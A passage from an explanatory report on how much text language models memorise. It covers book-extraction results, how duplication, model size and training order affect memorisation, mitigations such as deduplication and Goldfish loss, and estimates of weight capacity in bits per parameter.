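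Over such a long output, a model may drop a word or repeat a page, so a test for exact matches would miss most of what it reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues therefore define a measure they call near-verbatim recall. A program first finds the runs of words that the output shares with the book, in the same order. It joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards everything with fewer than 100 matching words. The measure is

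near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining runs ÷ words in the book

The measure probably understates how much of a book a model has reproduced, because it doesn't count the words in the gaps or passages that come out in the wrong order. It also requires a hundred matching words, which is much stricter than the usual 50 tokens.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book near-verbatim, compared with 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and at least 32% of three other books. Most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of the book being tested.

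A small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700. For four of the books, the table gives the length in words of the longest near-verbatim passage and, in brackets, the cost of the requests to continue.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 ($119.97) | 821 ($1.37) | 9,070 ($2.44) | 6,337 ($8.16) |
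| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 ($55.41) | 474 ($0.19) | 448 ($0.38) | 275 ($77.12) |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 ($134.87) | 205 ($0.16) | 571 ($0.52) | 1,816 ($23.40) |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 ($124.49) | 0 ($0.16) | 138 ($0.36) | 836 ($42.36) |

Extracting three quarters of a *Harry Potter* novel from Gemini cost $2.44, less than a new paperback, but a reader without the original wouldn't know which quarter was missing. Some costs in the table are low only because the run ended early.

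The failures had several causes. None of the four models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan. They also failed on the control, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. Grok reproduced *Nineteen Eighty-Four* word for word until the 24th request and then refused. GPT-4.1 refused early in every run, and for *Harry Potter* it stopped at the end of the first chapter. For *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote a scene with the right characters and events but in different words, which scores zero.

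A refusal reflects a model's safeguards and doesn't show how much of a book its weights contain. GPT-4.1 could have scored 4.0% whether its weights contain the whole novel or only the first chapter, and in further experiments Ahmed and colleagues did recover text from beyond the first chapters. The scores also can't be used to rank the four models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly report the run that recovered the most text. The scores apply only to the versions tested. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat app, and a newer model may have different training data and safeguards.

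Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the studies count similar matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), the study of further training that lacked negative controls, reports recovering up to 85–90% of some books, a figure similar to Claude's, but it counts any match of five consecutive words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* points out that such a match could be a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table".

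### Rates for ordinary text

Famous novels are a tiny part of what models train on. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* tested text closer to the ordinary, using 5,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B. The model reproduced 37 of them (0.74%) on the standard test with 50-token targets. It also completed one of 5,000 passages from entries dated after the training cutoff, but that passage turned out not to be truly unseen.

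With ten-token targets, the rate rose to 7.54%. The rate for unseen passages was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction at that length could be good prediction rather than memorization.

Even 0.74% may be high for the web as a whole, since many other sites copy Wikipedia and a typical web page has fewer duplicates. It is close to the 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B on random passages from Books3 and the 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B on the Enron emails, although the tests differ in detail. Although all three averages are about 1%, one of these models can reproduce an entire novel.

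### Averages and worst cases

Both can be true because an average rate doesn't show how the memorised text is spread across books. Two models trained on the same thousand books could each score 0.6% on a test of random passages, even if one had memorised six whole books and nothing else, while the other had memorised 0.6% of every book, perhaps a page or two from each. Six authors would have a serious complaint about the first model, but nobody would have much of one about the second. Llama 3.1 70B is more like the first model.

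An average describes the training data as a whole. A rate of 0.6% is clearly too low for the weights to replace the collection, and AI companies are right to cite such figures against the claim that a model stores everything it was trained on. But such figures don't show that memorisation is negligible, because 0.6% of a collection of nearly 200,000 books is as much text as about 1,200 whole books.

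George Orwell's publisher instead wants to know whether the weights contain *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Someone has to test that book to find out, because neither the average nor the result for *Harry Potter* can answer the question. A worst case can also refute a general denial. If a company says that its models don't store copies of what they learn from, one reproduced novel is enough to show that this isn't always true, even if that novel is untypical.

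### The effect of choosing famous books

The most quoted results come from books that researchers had reason to expect they could extract. Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Claude's 95.8% therefore comes from a favourable book in a favourable run, and is not an estimate of how much of a typical book Claude could recite.

The Books3 study allows a rough estimate of how much this matters, because it labels which books the researchers chose and which they drew at random. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 70B and cover the first 78 books, from Chinua Achebe to John Grisham, in the study's list, which is alphabetical by author.

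| | 41 chosen books | 37 random books |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 14.7% | 2.3% |
| Median coverage | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Books with coverage above 10% | 14 | 1 |

The mean for the chosen books was about six times the mean for the random ones. The true effect of picking famous books is probably larger, since the chosen group also includes little-known titles and works by authors who sued Meta. The only random book above 10% is *The Alchemist*, a worldwide bestseller. It accounts for more than half of the random group's mean, so even an average over randomly chosen books can depend heavily on one famous title. Thirty-seven books are also too few to estimate how many similar books Books3 contains.

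Still, a book's fame doesn't reliably predict its coverage. Coverage in Llama 3.1 70B is only 2.7% for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, 2.1% for *Gone Girl* and 1.2% for *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, all huge bestsellers. It is 90.8% for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a work of political philosophy from 1859.

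## How do repetition, model size and training data affect memorisation?

The number of copies in the training data probably explains much of the gap between *On Liberty* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Mill's book is out of copyright, so anyone may post the full text online, and a developer who collects text from the web is likely to pick up many copies. Few websites carry a recent bestseller in full. Model size and the amount of training data also matter, because a larger model memorises more from the same data, and a model trained on more data memorises less of any one text.

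### Three straight lines

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) published the best-known measurements in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile. They ran the standard extraction test on passages from the Pile, with 50-token targets and prompts of up to 450 tokens. Most text in the Pile occurs only a few times, so they drew equal numbers of passages from each level of duplication, from two copies up to about 900.

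The extractable share rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of the model's size, of the duplication count and of the prompt's length. For size, the line was

rise in extractable share = 19 percentage points × log₁₀(new size ÷ old size)

Increasing a model's size tenfold raises memorisation by 19 percentage points, whether from 600 million to 6 billion weights or from 6 billion to 60 billion. Each doubling adds about 6 points. This trend must eventually level off, because the model with 1.3 billion weights was already at 40%, and at this rate a model with about 2 trillion would reach 100%.

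The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450, a gain of about 10 percentage points each time the prompt length doubled. Carlini and colleagues plotted the same kind of line for duplication but did not report its slope.

Being better at predicting text in general can't explain why larger models complete more passages. OpenAI's GPT-2, which didn't train on the Pile, completed only about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. The percentages are high because the sample contains a lot of heavily duplicated text. On a random sample with long prompts, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%, a gain of less than 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size.

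### Do the lines hold for other models?

Several experiments have found that larger models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues found this again in Google's T5 models, which fill in deleted words, and in Meta's OPT models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared models of 1 and 3 billion weights trained under the same conditions, and the smaller one memorised less. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) used random sequences, which being better at English doesn't help a model predict, and larger models still memorised them after fewer presentations.

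The amounts vary widely between model families, though. T5-XL, with 3 billion weights, memorised 3.5% of the sequences that occur 100 times in its training data, while a GPT-Neo model of about the same size memorised 53.6%. The 66-billion-weight OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data and used only part of the Pile, and Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell which of these made the difference. The slope of 19 points describes GPT-Neo on one sample, so it isn't a reliable way to predict the figure for a new model.

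The effect of prompt length depends on where in the training text the prompt begins. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models on book excerpts of 8,192 tokens and then varied where in the excerpt the prompt began. A short prompt from the very beginning produced the best recall, and with the smaller models a longer one did worse. Recall fell sharply if the prompt began even 64 tokens further in. Longer prompts then helped, but never made up the whole loss. A tester who starts in the wrong place may therefore miss text that the model would recite from another starting point.

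### Repeated texts are a different kind of text

Duplication is harder to study than model size, because the texts that are often copied on the web are not a random sample. Licences, code templates and famous speeches have many copies, but they also differ from other text in ways that may make them easier to memorise.

Carlini and colleagues found that T5 was more likely to memorise sequences with 138 to 158 copies than sequences with 159 to 196 copies, by a margin too large for chance. When they read the sequences, they found that the group with fewer copies was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) likewise found that models memorise predictable sequences far more often than surprising ones. But predictability is a good guide only to which rare sequences a model has memorised, not to which highly duplicated ones it has.

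A graph of memorisation against duplication count mixes these influences. Separating them requires training a model on similar texts, each repeated a randomly chosen number of times.

### The Hubble experiment

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this at a larger scale than earlier controlled studies. They started with a collection of web pages and inserted passages from old books, Wikipedia articles on recent events, biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly chose how many times to insert each text: 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

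The main experiment has eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion weights), two amounts of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data (with and without the insertions). The insertions make up 0.08% of the smaller training set and have no visible effect on the models' general abilities.

The number of copies needed to detect memorisation depends on the test. When prompted with 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and asked for the next 100, the 8-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion tokens reproduced none of the passages exactly at four copies, but began to reproduce some at 16. Its loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was clearly lower at four copies than for passages absent from its training data. Four copies were also enough for the models to start preferring the inserted wording of a sentence to a paraphrase with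 the same meaning. With 16 copies of a biography, the same 8-billion-weight model filled in a missing personal detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the others.

The 8-billion-weight models memorised more than the 1-billion-weight ones at every level of duplication. When the number of copies was fixed, the smaller model memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the larger one did only slightly better on the popular ones. This supports the idea that *On Liberty* has high coverage because of how many copies were in the training data, not because people discuss it.

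Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with much longer texts. Their training data of about 83 billion tokens included 500 book excerpts at each level of duplication. The table gives the longest exact continuation they obtained from a 50-token prompt and, in brackets, how many of the 500 excerpts reached that length.

| Copies | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
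| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

When the training data held fewer than eight copies of an excerpt, no model reproduced even 50 tokens of it. At 128 copies, the largest model reproduced about 6,000 words without an error for half of the excerpts, while the 3-billion-weight model did so for only three excerpts. Model size and repetition evidently multiply each other's effect, and fitting a separate straight line to each of the three factors would hide this.

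### Dilution

On nearly every Hubble test, memorisation of the same inserted texts rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the whole collection. A password that occurs once, for example, is safer in a larger collection.

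If memorisation depended only on relative frequency, a text with 16 copies among 100 billion tokens would need 80 copies among 500 billion to be memorised equally well, and 2,400 among the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. Hubble establishes that dilution happens, but it compares only two collection sizes, so it is weaker evidence that the effect is exactly proportional, especially over a further thirtyfold increase in size.

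### Forgetting, and whether to put sensitive text first or last

Dilution works because training on later texts keeps changing the weights, so a model can forget text it had memorised. *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024) tracked this process in OLMo-7B, whose developers had saved copies of the weights throughout training. It tested 1.2 million training sequences on 112 of these saved versions, using a 32-token prompt and a 32-token target. At least one version had memorised 3.7% of the sequences. The final model had memorised 2.19%, and only 0.09% were memorised in every version after training began. Many sequences were forgotten in one version and memorised again in a later one.

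Wei and colleagues trained six further Hubble models, each with 1 billion weights, to test whether it matters when the texts appear in training. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorised them. When they inserted the same texts only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained with the texts spread throughout. They therefore recommend that developers put sensitive data early in training.

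Leybzon recommends avoiding both the beginning and the end of training, because sequences that OLMo memorised early were more likely to stay memorised. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a pair of open models from Switzerland, contains weak evidence of the same effect. Book excerpts that the developers added during the first 9 trillion tokens seemed to leave a stronger trace than those added during the next 3 trillion.

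Hubble is the better evidence here, because it inserted the same texts at different times. Apertus used a different set of excerpts for each period, and its developers warn that one set may be harder to memorise. In OLMo, many of the sequences that stayed memorised follow a template, such as contact details, so close variants probably kept appearing in the training data. A model should gradually forget a text that appears only early in training, with no close variants later. Still, the Hubble models in this test are small, and earlier research that Leybzon cites found that forgetting levels off at a baseline that depends mainly on model size. A much larger model may therefore not forget early text.

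### Texts that occur only once

In the GPT-Neo study, models rarely memorised text that occurred only once. *Position* (2026), a paper on how models change during training, argues that real memorisation takes substantial repetition. It attributes many apparent exceptions to templates and common patterns that a model can reconstruct, as with the surname website described earlier.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports contrary evidence for large models. The researchers took finished models with between 1 and 405 billion weights and trained them further on long Wikipedia articles, showing 200 of them once, 200 four times and 200 six times. They then checked whether each model could produce the last 50 tokens of an article. Models with up to 13 billion weights did so for less than 1% of articles on average, even after six passes. The 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 reproduced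 the endings of 47% and 67% of articles respectively after six passes, and about 5% after a single pass. The researchers call this "catastrophic memorization" and warn that even perfect deduplication might not prevent it.

That 5% probably overstates the risk of memorisation from a single pass. Llama 3.1 had certainly been trained on Wikipedia already, so the single pass wasn't really the first. The researchers also tested the models almost immediately, before further training could make them forget. And the experiment continued the training of a finished model, and *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that relatively little work has studied how verbatim memorisation scales in that setting.

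A control group of 200 Wikipedia articles is more informative, because the researchers did no further training on these articles. Llama 3.1 405B still completed over 10% of them, while the smaller Llama 3.1 models completed very few, even though their training data also included Wikipedia. So the largest model had kept text from its original training that the smaller ones hadn't. But Wikipedia articles have many copies online, so this isn't evidence about texts that occur only once.

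*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* removes that doubt by using random sequences, and found that large models could memorise some of them after seeing them once. After training to memorise some random sequences, a model also needed fewer presentations to memorise new ones. It is unclear whether training on ordinary web text has the same effect.

### Removing duplicates

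If copies cause memorisation, deleting them should reduce it. To find exact duplicates, a program can build a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts identical passages next to each other, so the program can find and delete them without comparing every pair of documents.

Near-duplicates need a looser test. The program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and compares the sets:

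similarity = runs that both documents contain ÷ runs that either document contains

Two versions of a press release with different headlines might score 0.95, so the program would keep only one. A method called MinHash estimates this score from a short fingerprint of each document, which makes the method practical for billions of pages.

Katherine Lee and colleagues had trained three models with 1.5 billion weights on versions of the same web collection: one on the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without any repeated 50-token string. When Carlini and colleagues tested them in 2022, the model trained on the original collection had memorised 3.6% of the sequences with fewer than 35 copies, while the model trained without repeated strings had memorised 1.2%. For sequences with more than about 100 copies, however, deduplication made no difference. Carlini and colleagues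 suspect that deduplication always misses some copies, and a text with hundreds of copies is more likely to keep some.

Deduplication often misses quotations and reposts. If a 2,000-word review quotes 60 words from a 100,000-word novel, the similarity between the two documents is less than 0.001. No sensible threshold would remove the review, yet a thousand such reviews could together supply the novel's best-known pages. The exact method would catch a quotation of 50 tokens or more, but only if every token matches. The book excerpts in the Apertus experiment have a line break about every 21 tokens. If another website breaks the lines elsewhere, the two versions may not share a single run of 50 tokens, even though a reader would call them identical.

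### Changing the training procedure

Other methods leave the copies in place and change how the model trains on them. The most thoroughly tested is Goldfish loss, from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). It leaves a fixed fraction of the tokens, for example one in four, out of the loss, so the model has to guess them when reproducing the passage. The preceding tokens determine which ones it skips, so a repeated passage has the same gaps every time and further copies don't fill them in.

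Suppose goldfish loss skips 12 tokens of a 50-token target, and a model has memorised the other 38 perfectly and guesses each skipped token correctly 70% of the time. Its chance of producing the whole target is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. For a 500-token passage with 125 skipped tokens, the chance is about 4 in 10²⁰. Goldfish loss therefore prevents long recitations much better than short ones, but the weights may still hold most of the wording.

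*Democratizing AI* found that a version of Goldfish loss that skips half the tokens reduced memorisation in the 70-billion-weight models to about the level of the control articles. Apertus used Goldfish loss throughout its training on 15 trillion tokens. Its developers inserted book excerpts into the training data up to 128 times, and neither the 8-billion-weight nor the 70-billion-weight model reproduced them any better than excerpts that weren't in the data. Dilution must also have contributed to this apparently huge improvement on the 248 excerpts in the table above, because Apertus trained on about 180 times as much text as Xu and colleagues' models.

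Like deduplication, goldfish loss can fail when copies of a text differ slightly. A stray space or line break changes which tokens it skips, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. Apertus, which was trained with goldfish loss, closely reproduced 22 of 10,672 excerpts, all from much-copied works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution.

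The main drawback is slower training. A model that skips one token in four lags behind an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It catches up once it has trained on as many unskipped tokens as the ordinary model, which takes a third more text or further passes over the same text. The two then perform about equally well on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) try to confine memorisation to a part of the model that the developer can remove. Memorised text is difficult to delete from an ordinary model because the weights that store it also support the model's general language ability. Their method gives each repeated text its own small set of neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that text. Details specific to the text tend to collect in these neurons because training on other texts doesn't overwrite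 what they store.

Tests of this method used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. In an ordinary model, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Removing the special neurons closed just over half of this gap, and the model still predicted new text as well as the ordinary one did. It also did better than a model trained without the duplicates, since models still learn something useful from repeated text. The developer has to identify which passages are copies of the same text, but the method tolerates errors in up to about 10% of these labels.

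Xu and colleagues suggest an easier method: placing sensitive text deeper inside a training excerpt, since prompts work best when taken from the beginning. This made the text much harder to extract and didn't harm the model's general performance, but the model may still have memorised the text.

### Larger models trained on more data

A new model usually has more weights and more training data than the last one, and these have opposite effects on memorisation. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) found that, in small models with 2 to 16 layers, adding layers increased memorisation and adding training data reduced it.

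Which effect is stronger should depend on how the number of copies of a text grows with the training data. A patient's note that occurs once still occurs once when the developer collects thirty times as much text, so its relative frequency falls to a thirtieth. But a larger web crawl also picks up more quotations and pirated copies of a famous novel, so the novel's relative frequency may hardly change, while the larger model needs fewer copies to memorise it. The gap in memorisation between famous and obscure texts should therefore widen.

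The books from the previous section fit this prediction. Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more of the first *Harry Potter* novel than Llama 1 65B did, but both memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*. The two models are almost the same size, and the later one trained on far more text, so dilution alone should have made it memorise less of every book. Extra copies of the *Harry Potter* novel are a likely explanation, but Meta may also have made more passes over its books. Each extra pass trains the model on every book in the collection again, even if the developer has removed all duplicates.

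There is little evidence on how much the largest models memorise rare texts. Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2022 that models with hundreds of times as many weights as GPT-Neo would memorise many sequences that occur only a few times. The largest models in Hubble and in the experiment by Xu and colleagues have 8 billion weights. The largest Apertus model has 70 billion, but it was trained with Goldfish loss, so we can't use it to tell what a model of that size would memorise in ordinary training.

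## How much information can the weights hold in total?

Larger models memorise more, but no model can memorise more than its weights can hold. People who deny that models contain their training data often argue that the data can't be inside because it takes up thousands of gigabytes and the weights take up only a few. The AI music company Suno has used a version of this argument in court. Testing the argument requires knowing how much information the weights can hold and how much information a text contains.

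### Measuring capacity with random strings

A file that stores each weight as a 16-bit number can't hold more than 16 bits per parameter, but training may use only part of that. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2026), in *How much can language models memorize?*, the final version of a 2025 paper with almost the same title, measured how much it uses. They trained GPT-style models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar to learn, and knowing one string doesn't help to predict another. If a trained model shortens the description of a random string, it must have stored information about that particular string:

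memorised bits = bits needed by blind guessing − bits needed with the model's help

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method with strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without the model, each token takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits to encode, so a whole string takes 704. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the string takes only 64 bits, and the model has memorised the other 640. As a check, they scored 1,024 strings that weren't in the training data, and the models shortened the encoding of each by less than a quarter of a bit.

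The experimenter then keeps adding strings until the total stops rising, and that final total is the capacity. In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, with 197,000 trainable weights, increasing the training data from 1.4 million to 5.8 million bits raised the memorised total only from 620,000 to 653,000 bits.

Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 doubled the file size but raised the capacity only slightly, to 3.83 bits per weight. The size of a weights file in gigabytes is therefore a poor guide to how much training data it can hold.

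For real text, the researchers divide what a model has learned into two parts. Generalisation is information about the process that produced the data, such as the fact that recipes often say "preheat the oven". Unintended memorisation is information about the particular dataset, such as the odd amount of cardamom in one family's recipe. Random strings give a clean measurement of memorisation because generalisation is zero. For English, the split depends on the reference the researchers compare the model with.

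When Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger datasets, the models memorised until they reached capacity. On still larger datasets, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. This makes sense because a rule of grammar saves a few bits on each of millions of sentences, while a memorised sentence saves bits only where it occurs.

### Why other measurements give different figures

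Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They wrote biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which together carry about 47 bits per person. In the main experiments, the wording changed every time a person came up, and the measurement counted only the facts. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. They stress that this isn't word-for-word memorisation, since the model can use the facts to answer questions. Storing a fact in a form that works under any wording probably takes more capacity than storing one fixed string.

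In the same study, rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce the capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer models trained on four-token equations with random answers. This is much lower than the 3.6 bits for random strings. The measurement counts only the answer, which carries around 7 bits, although the model must also learn to tell thousands of very similar equations apart. The figure is therefore probably a bad guide to how much running text a large model can hold.

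Tan and colleagues measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model and often share as a separate file. LoRA adapters, the type they studied, stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, depending partly on where the extra weights sit. Adapters of about the same size stored 3.06 bits in the layers that process each token separately and 2.03 bits in the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. When they trained all the weights of the same small model, the measured amount rose with training time, from 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000.

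| What the weights had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Random strings, all weights trained (Tan and colleagues) | 3.95 |
| Random strings, all weights trained (Morris and colleagues) | about 3.6 |
| Random strings, adapters only (Tan and colleagues) | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Invented facts, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 |
| Invented facts, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 |
| Random answers to short equations (Song and Ye) | 0.785 |

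These figures all measure what ordinary training stored, so a better training method might store more. They also come from models much smaller than the ones in the lawsuits. Some indirect evidence suggests that the rough scale holds for larger models. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked obscure factual questions of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the number of weights, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If developers had found a way to store far more facts per weight, the newer models should have done better.

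Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. For these, Li found that the total number of weights predicts factual knowledge better than the number in use at one time. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts had a capacity only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model, even though it used 8.8% of its weights at a time. The total is therefore the right number for capacity estimates.

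### How many bits does a book take?

A language model can compress a book by arithmetic coding, and the compressed size is an estimate of how much information the book contains. A program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece among the possible second tokens, and so on. The width of the final piece equals the probability p of the whole text, so writing down a number inside it takes about −log₂ p bits. Anyone with the same model can use that number to repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly.

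In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Llama 2's result is about 0.7 bits per character, or roughly 3 bits per token at four characters to a token. Llama 2 had probably trained on much of Wikipedia, so an unfamiliar novel would take somewhat more bits per token.

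The 8.9% is the information that the weights don't supply, so this result doesn't make the model a compressed copy of Wikipedia. Recovering the gigabyte requires both the weights and another 89 megabytes. A memorised passage requires almost no extra information. A 50-token passage at the 0.1% extraction threshold takes about 10 bits beyond the weights, compared with about 150 for ordinary prose.

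Llama 2's weights take up 14 gigabytes, so if they count towards the compressed size, a gigabyte of data comes to 1,409% of its original size after compression. Delétang and colleagues also mention counting the training program, which is much shorter, instead of the weights. The recipient then has to train the model again while decoding, which takes a lot of computing.

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is lossy compression, in which the model keeps only the information in its data that is relevant to its objective. This is a better description than the artists' "compressed copy of each item", but it does not specify how much of any one item the model keeps.

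The compression view also helps explain why repetition matters so much. Delétang and colleagues point out that training a model to predict its data is mathematically the same as training it to compress the data. A novel of 130,000 tokens at 3 bits each comes to 390,000 bits. If the novel occurs once in the training data, storing it uses 390,000 bits of capacity and saves at most that many. If it occurs 1,000 times, storing it uses the same capacity but saves up to 390 million bits.

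### Is a model too small to contain its training data?

The table applies these figures to models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 models were.

| | 8 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 gigabytes | 31.5 gigabytes |
| Capacity per training token | 0.002 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Share of capacity that one novel needs | 0.0014% | 0.00015% |
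| Novels that would fill it | about 74,000 | about 650,000 |

At 3 bits per token, the training data comes to 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times what the smaller model can hold. Some of the data is duplicated, which lowers the total, but not nearly enough for the data to fit. So the argument from size is correct about the training data as a whole.

The argument from size fails for any particular book, and also for a large library. Even at Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per parameter, one novel would need less than 0.01% of the smaller model's capacity. If the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 average 130,000 tokens, they come to about 78 billion bits. That is less than a third of the capacity of the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, so on size alone it could contain all of them. Extraction tests suggest that it doesn't, since only about 0.6% of random passages from those books pass the usual threshold.

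Adapters, by contrast, can often hold more information than their training data contains. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million weights and can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Suppose a hospital trains one on 10,000 patient notes of 500 tokens each. At 3 bits per token, the notes come to 15 million bits, less than a fifth of the capacity. The hospital therefore couldn't use the adapter's size to argue that it doesn't contain the notes.

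### Capacity that training leaves unused

That wouldn't show the notes are in the adapter, either. Capacity is an upper limit, and training may use very little of it for particular examples. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per weight, it had room for over 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. The model could already do most of the sums, so it had little need to memorise the answers.

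They got a very different result when the secrets planted in the training data were random eight-digit numbers, which nobody could work out. Each number contained 26.4 bits of information. After three passes over the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers among its own attempts, the adapter stored nothing about these numbers because the model never happened to guess one.

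Song and Ye also found that a model with enough capacity to memorise may not do so. They trained models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers but learned the general rule straight away. These models would have taken longer to memorise the answers than to learn the rule.

Ordinary training data contains many kinds of information, which share the weights' limited capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text, the amount the models stored fell by a factor of 20 for people who appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 for those who appeared 1,000 times. The reduction is greatest for rare facts, so the capacity available for them may be far below the total.

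Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that when a model has too little room for a long list of random facts, such as phone numbers, the most space-efficient strategy is to remain confident about all the true ones and become equally confident about some false ones. In the simplest version, a system that accepts every true number and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of false ones needs about log₂(1/ε) bits for each true number. That is about 6.6 bits per true number if it wrongly accepts one false number in 100, and about 20 if it wrongly accepts one in a million. A model's confidence in a phone number is therefore poor evidence that the weights contain the whole number, unless someone checks that the model is less confident about false ones.

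### Does accurate prediction require memorisation?

OpenAI called memorisation a bug. There is a body of theory on which some of it is unavoidable in an accurate model.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the fact that most collections of data have a long tail of rare cases. Suppose a program learns to label 50,000 photographs, and one unusual kind of bird appears in a single photograph. That kind of bird may never appear again, or it may make up one in 50,000 of all future photographs. The program can't tell which from one example. If it ignores all such cases, it will mislabel the ones that recur, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels of them all.

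Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 kinds of item, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. In a sample of 50,000, about 17% of the examples are each the only one of their kind. A program that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

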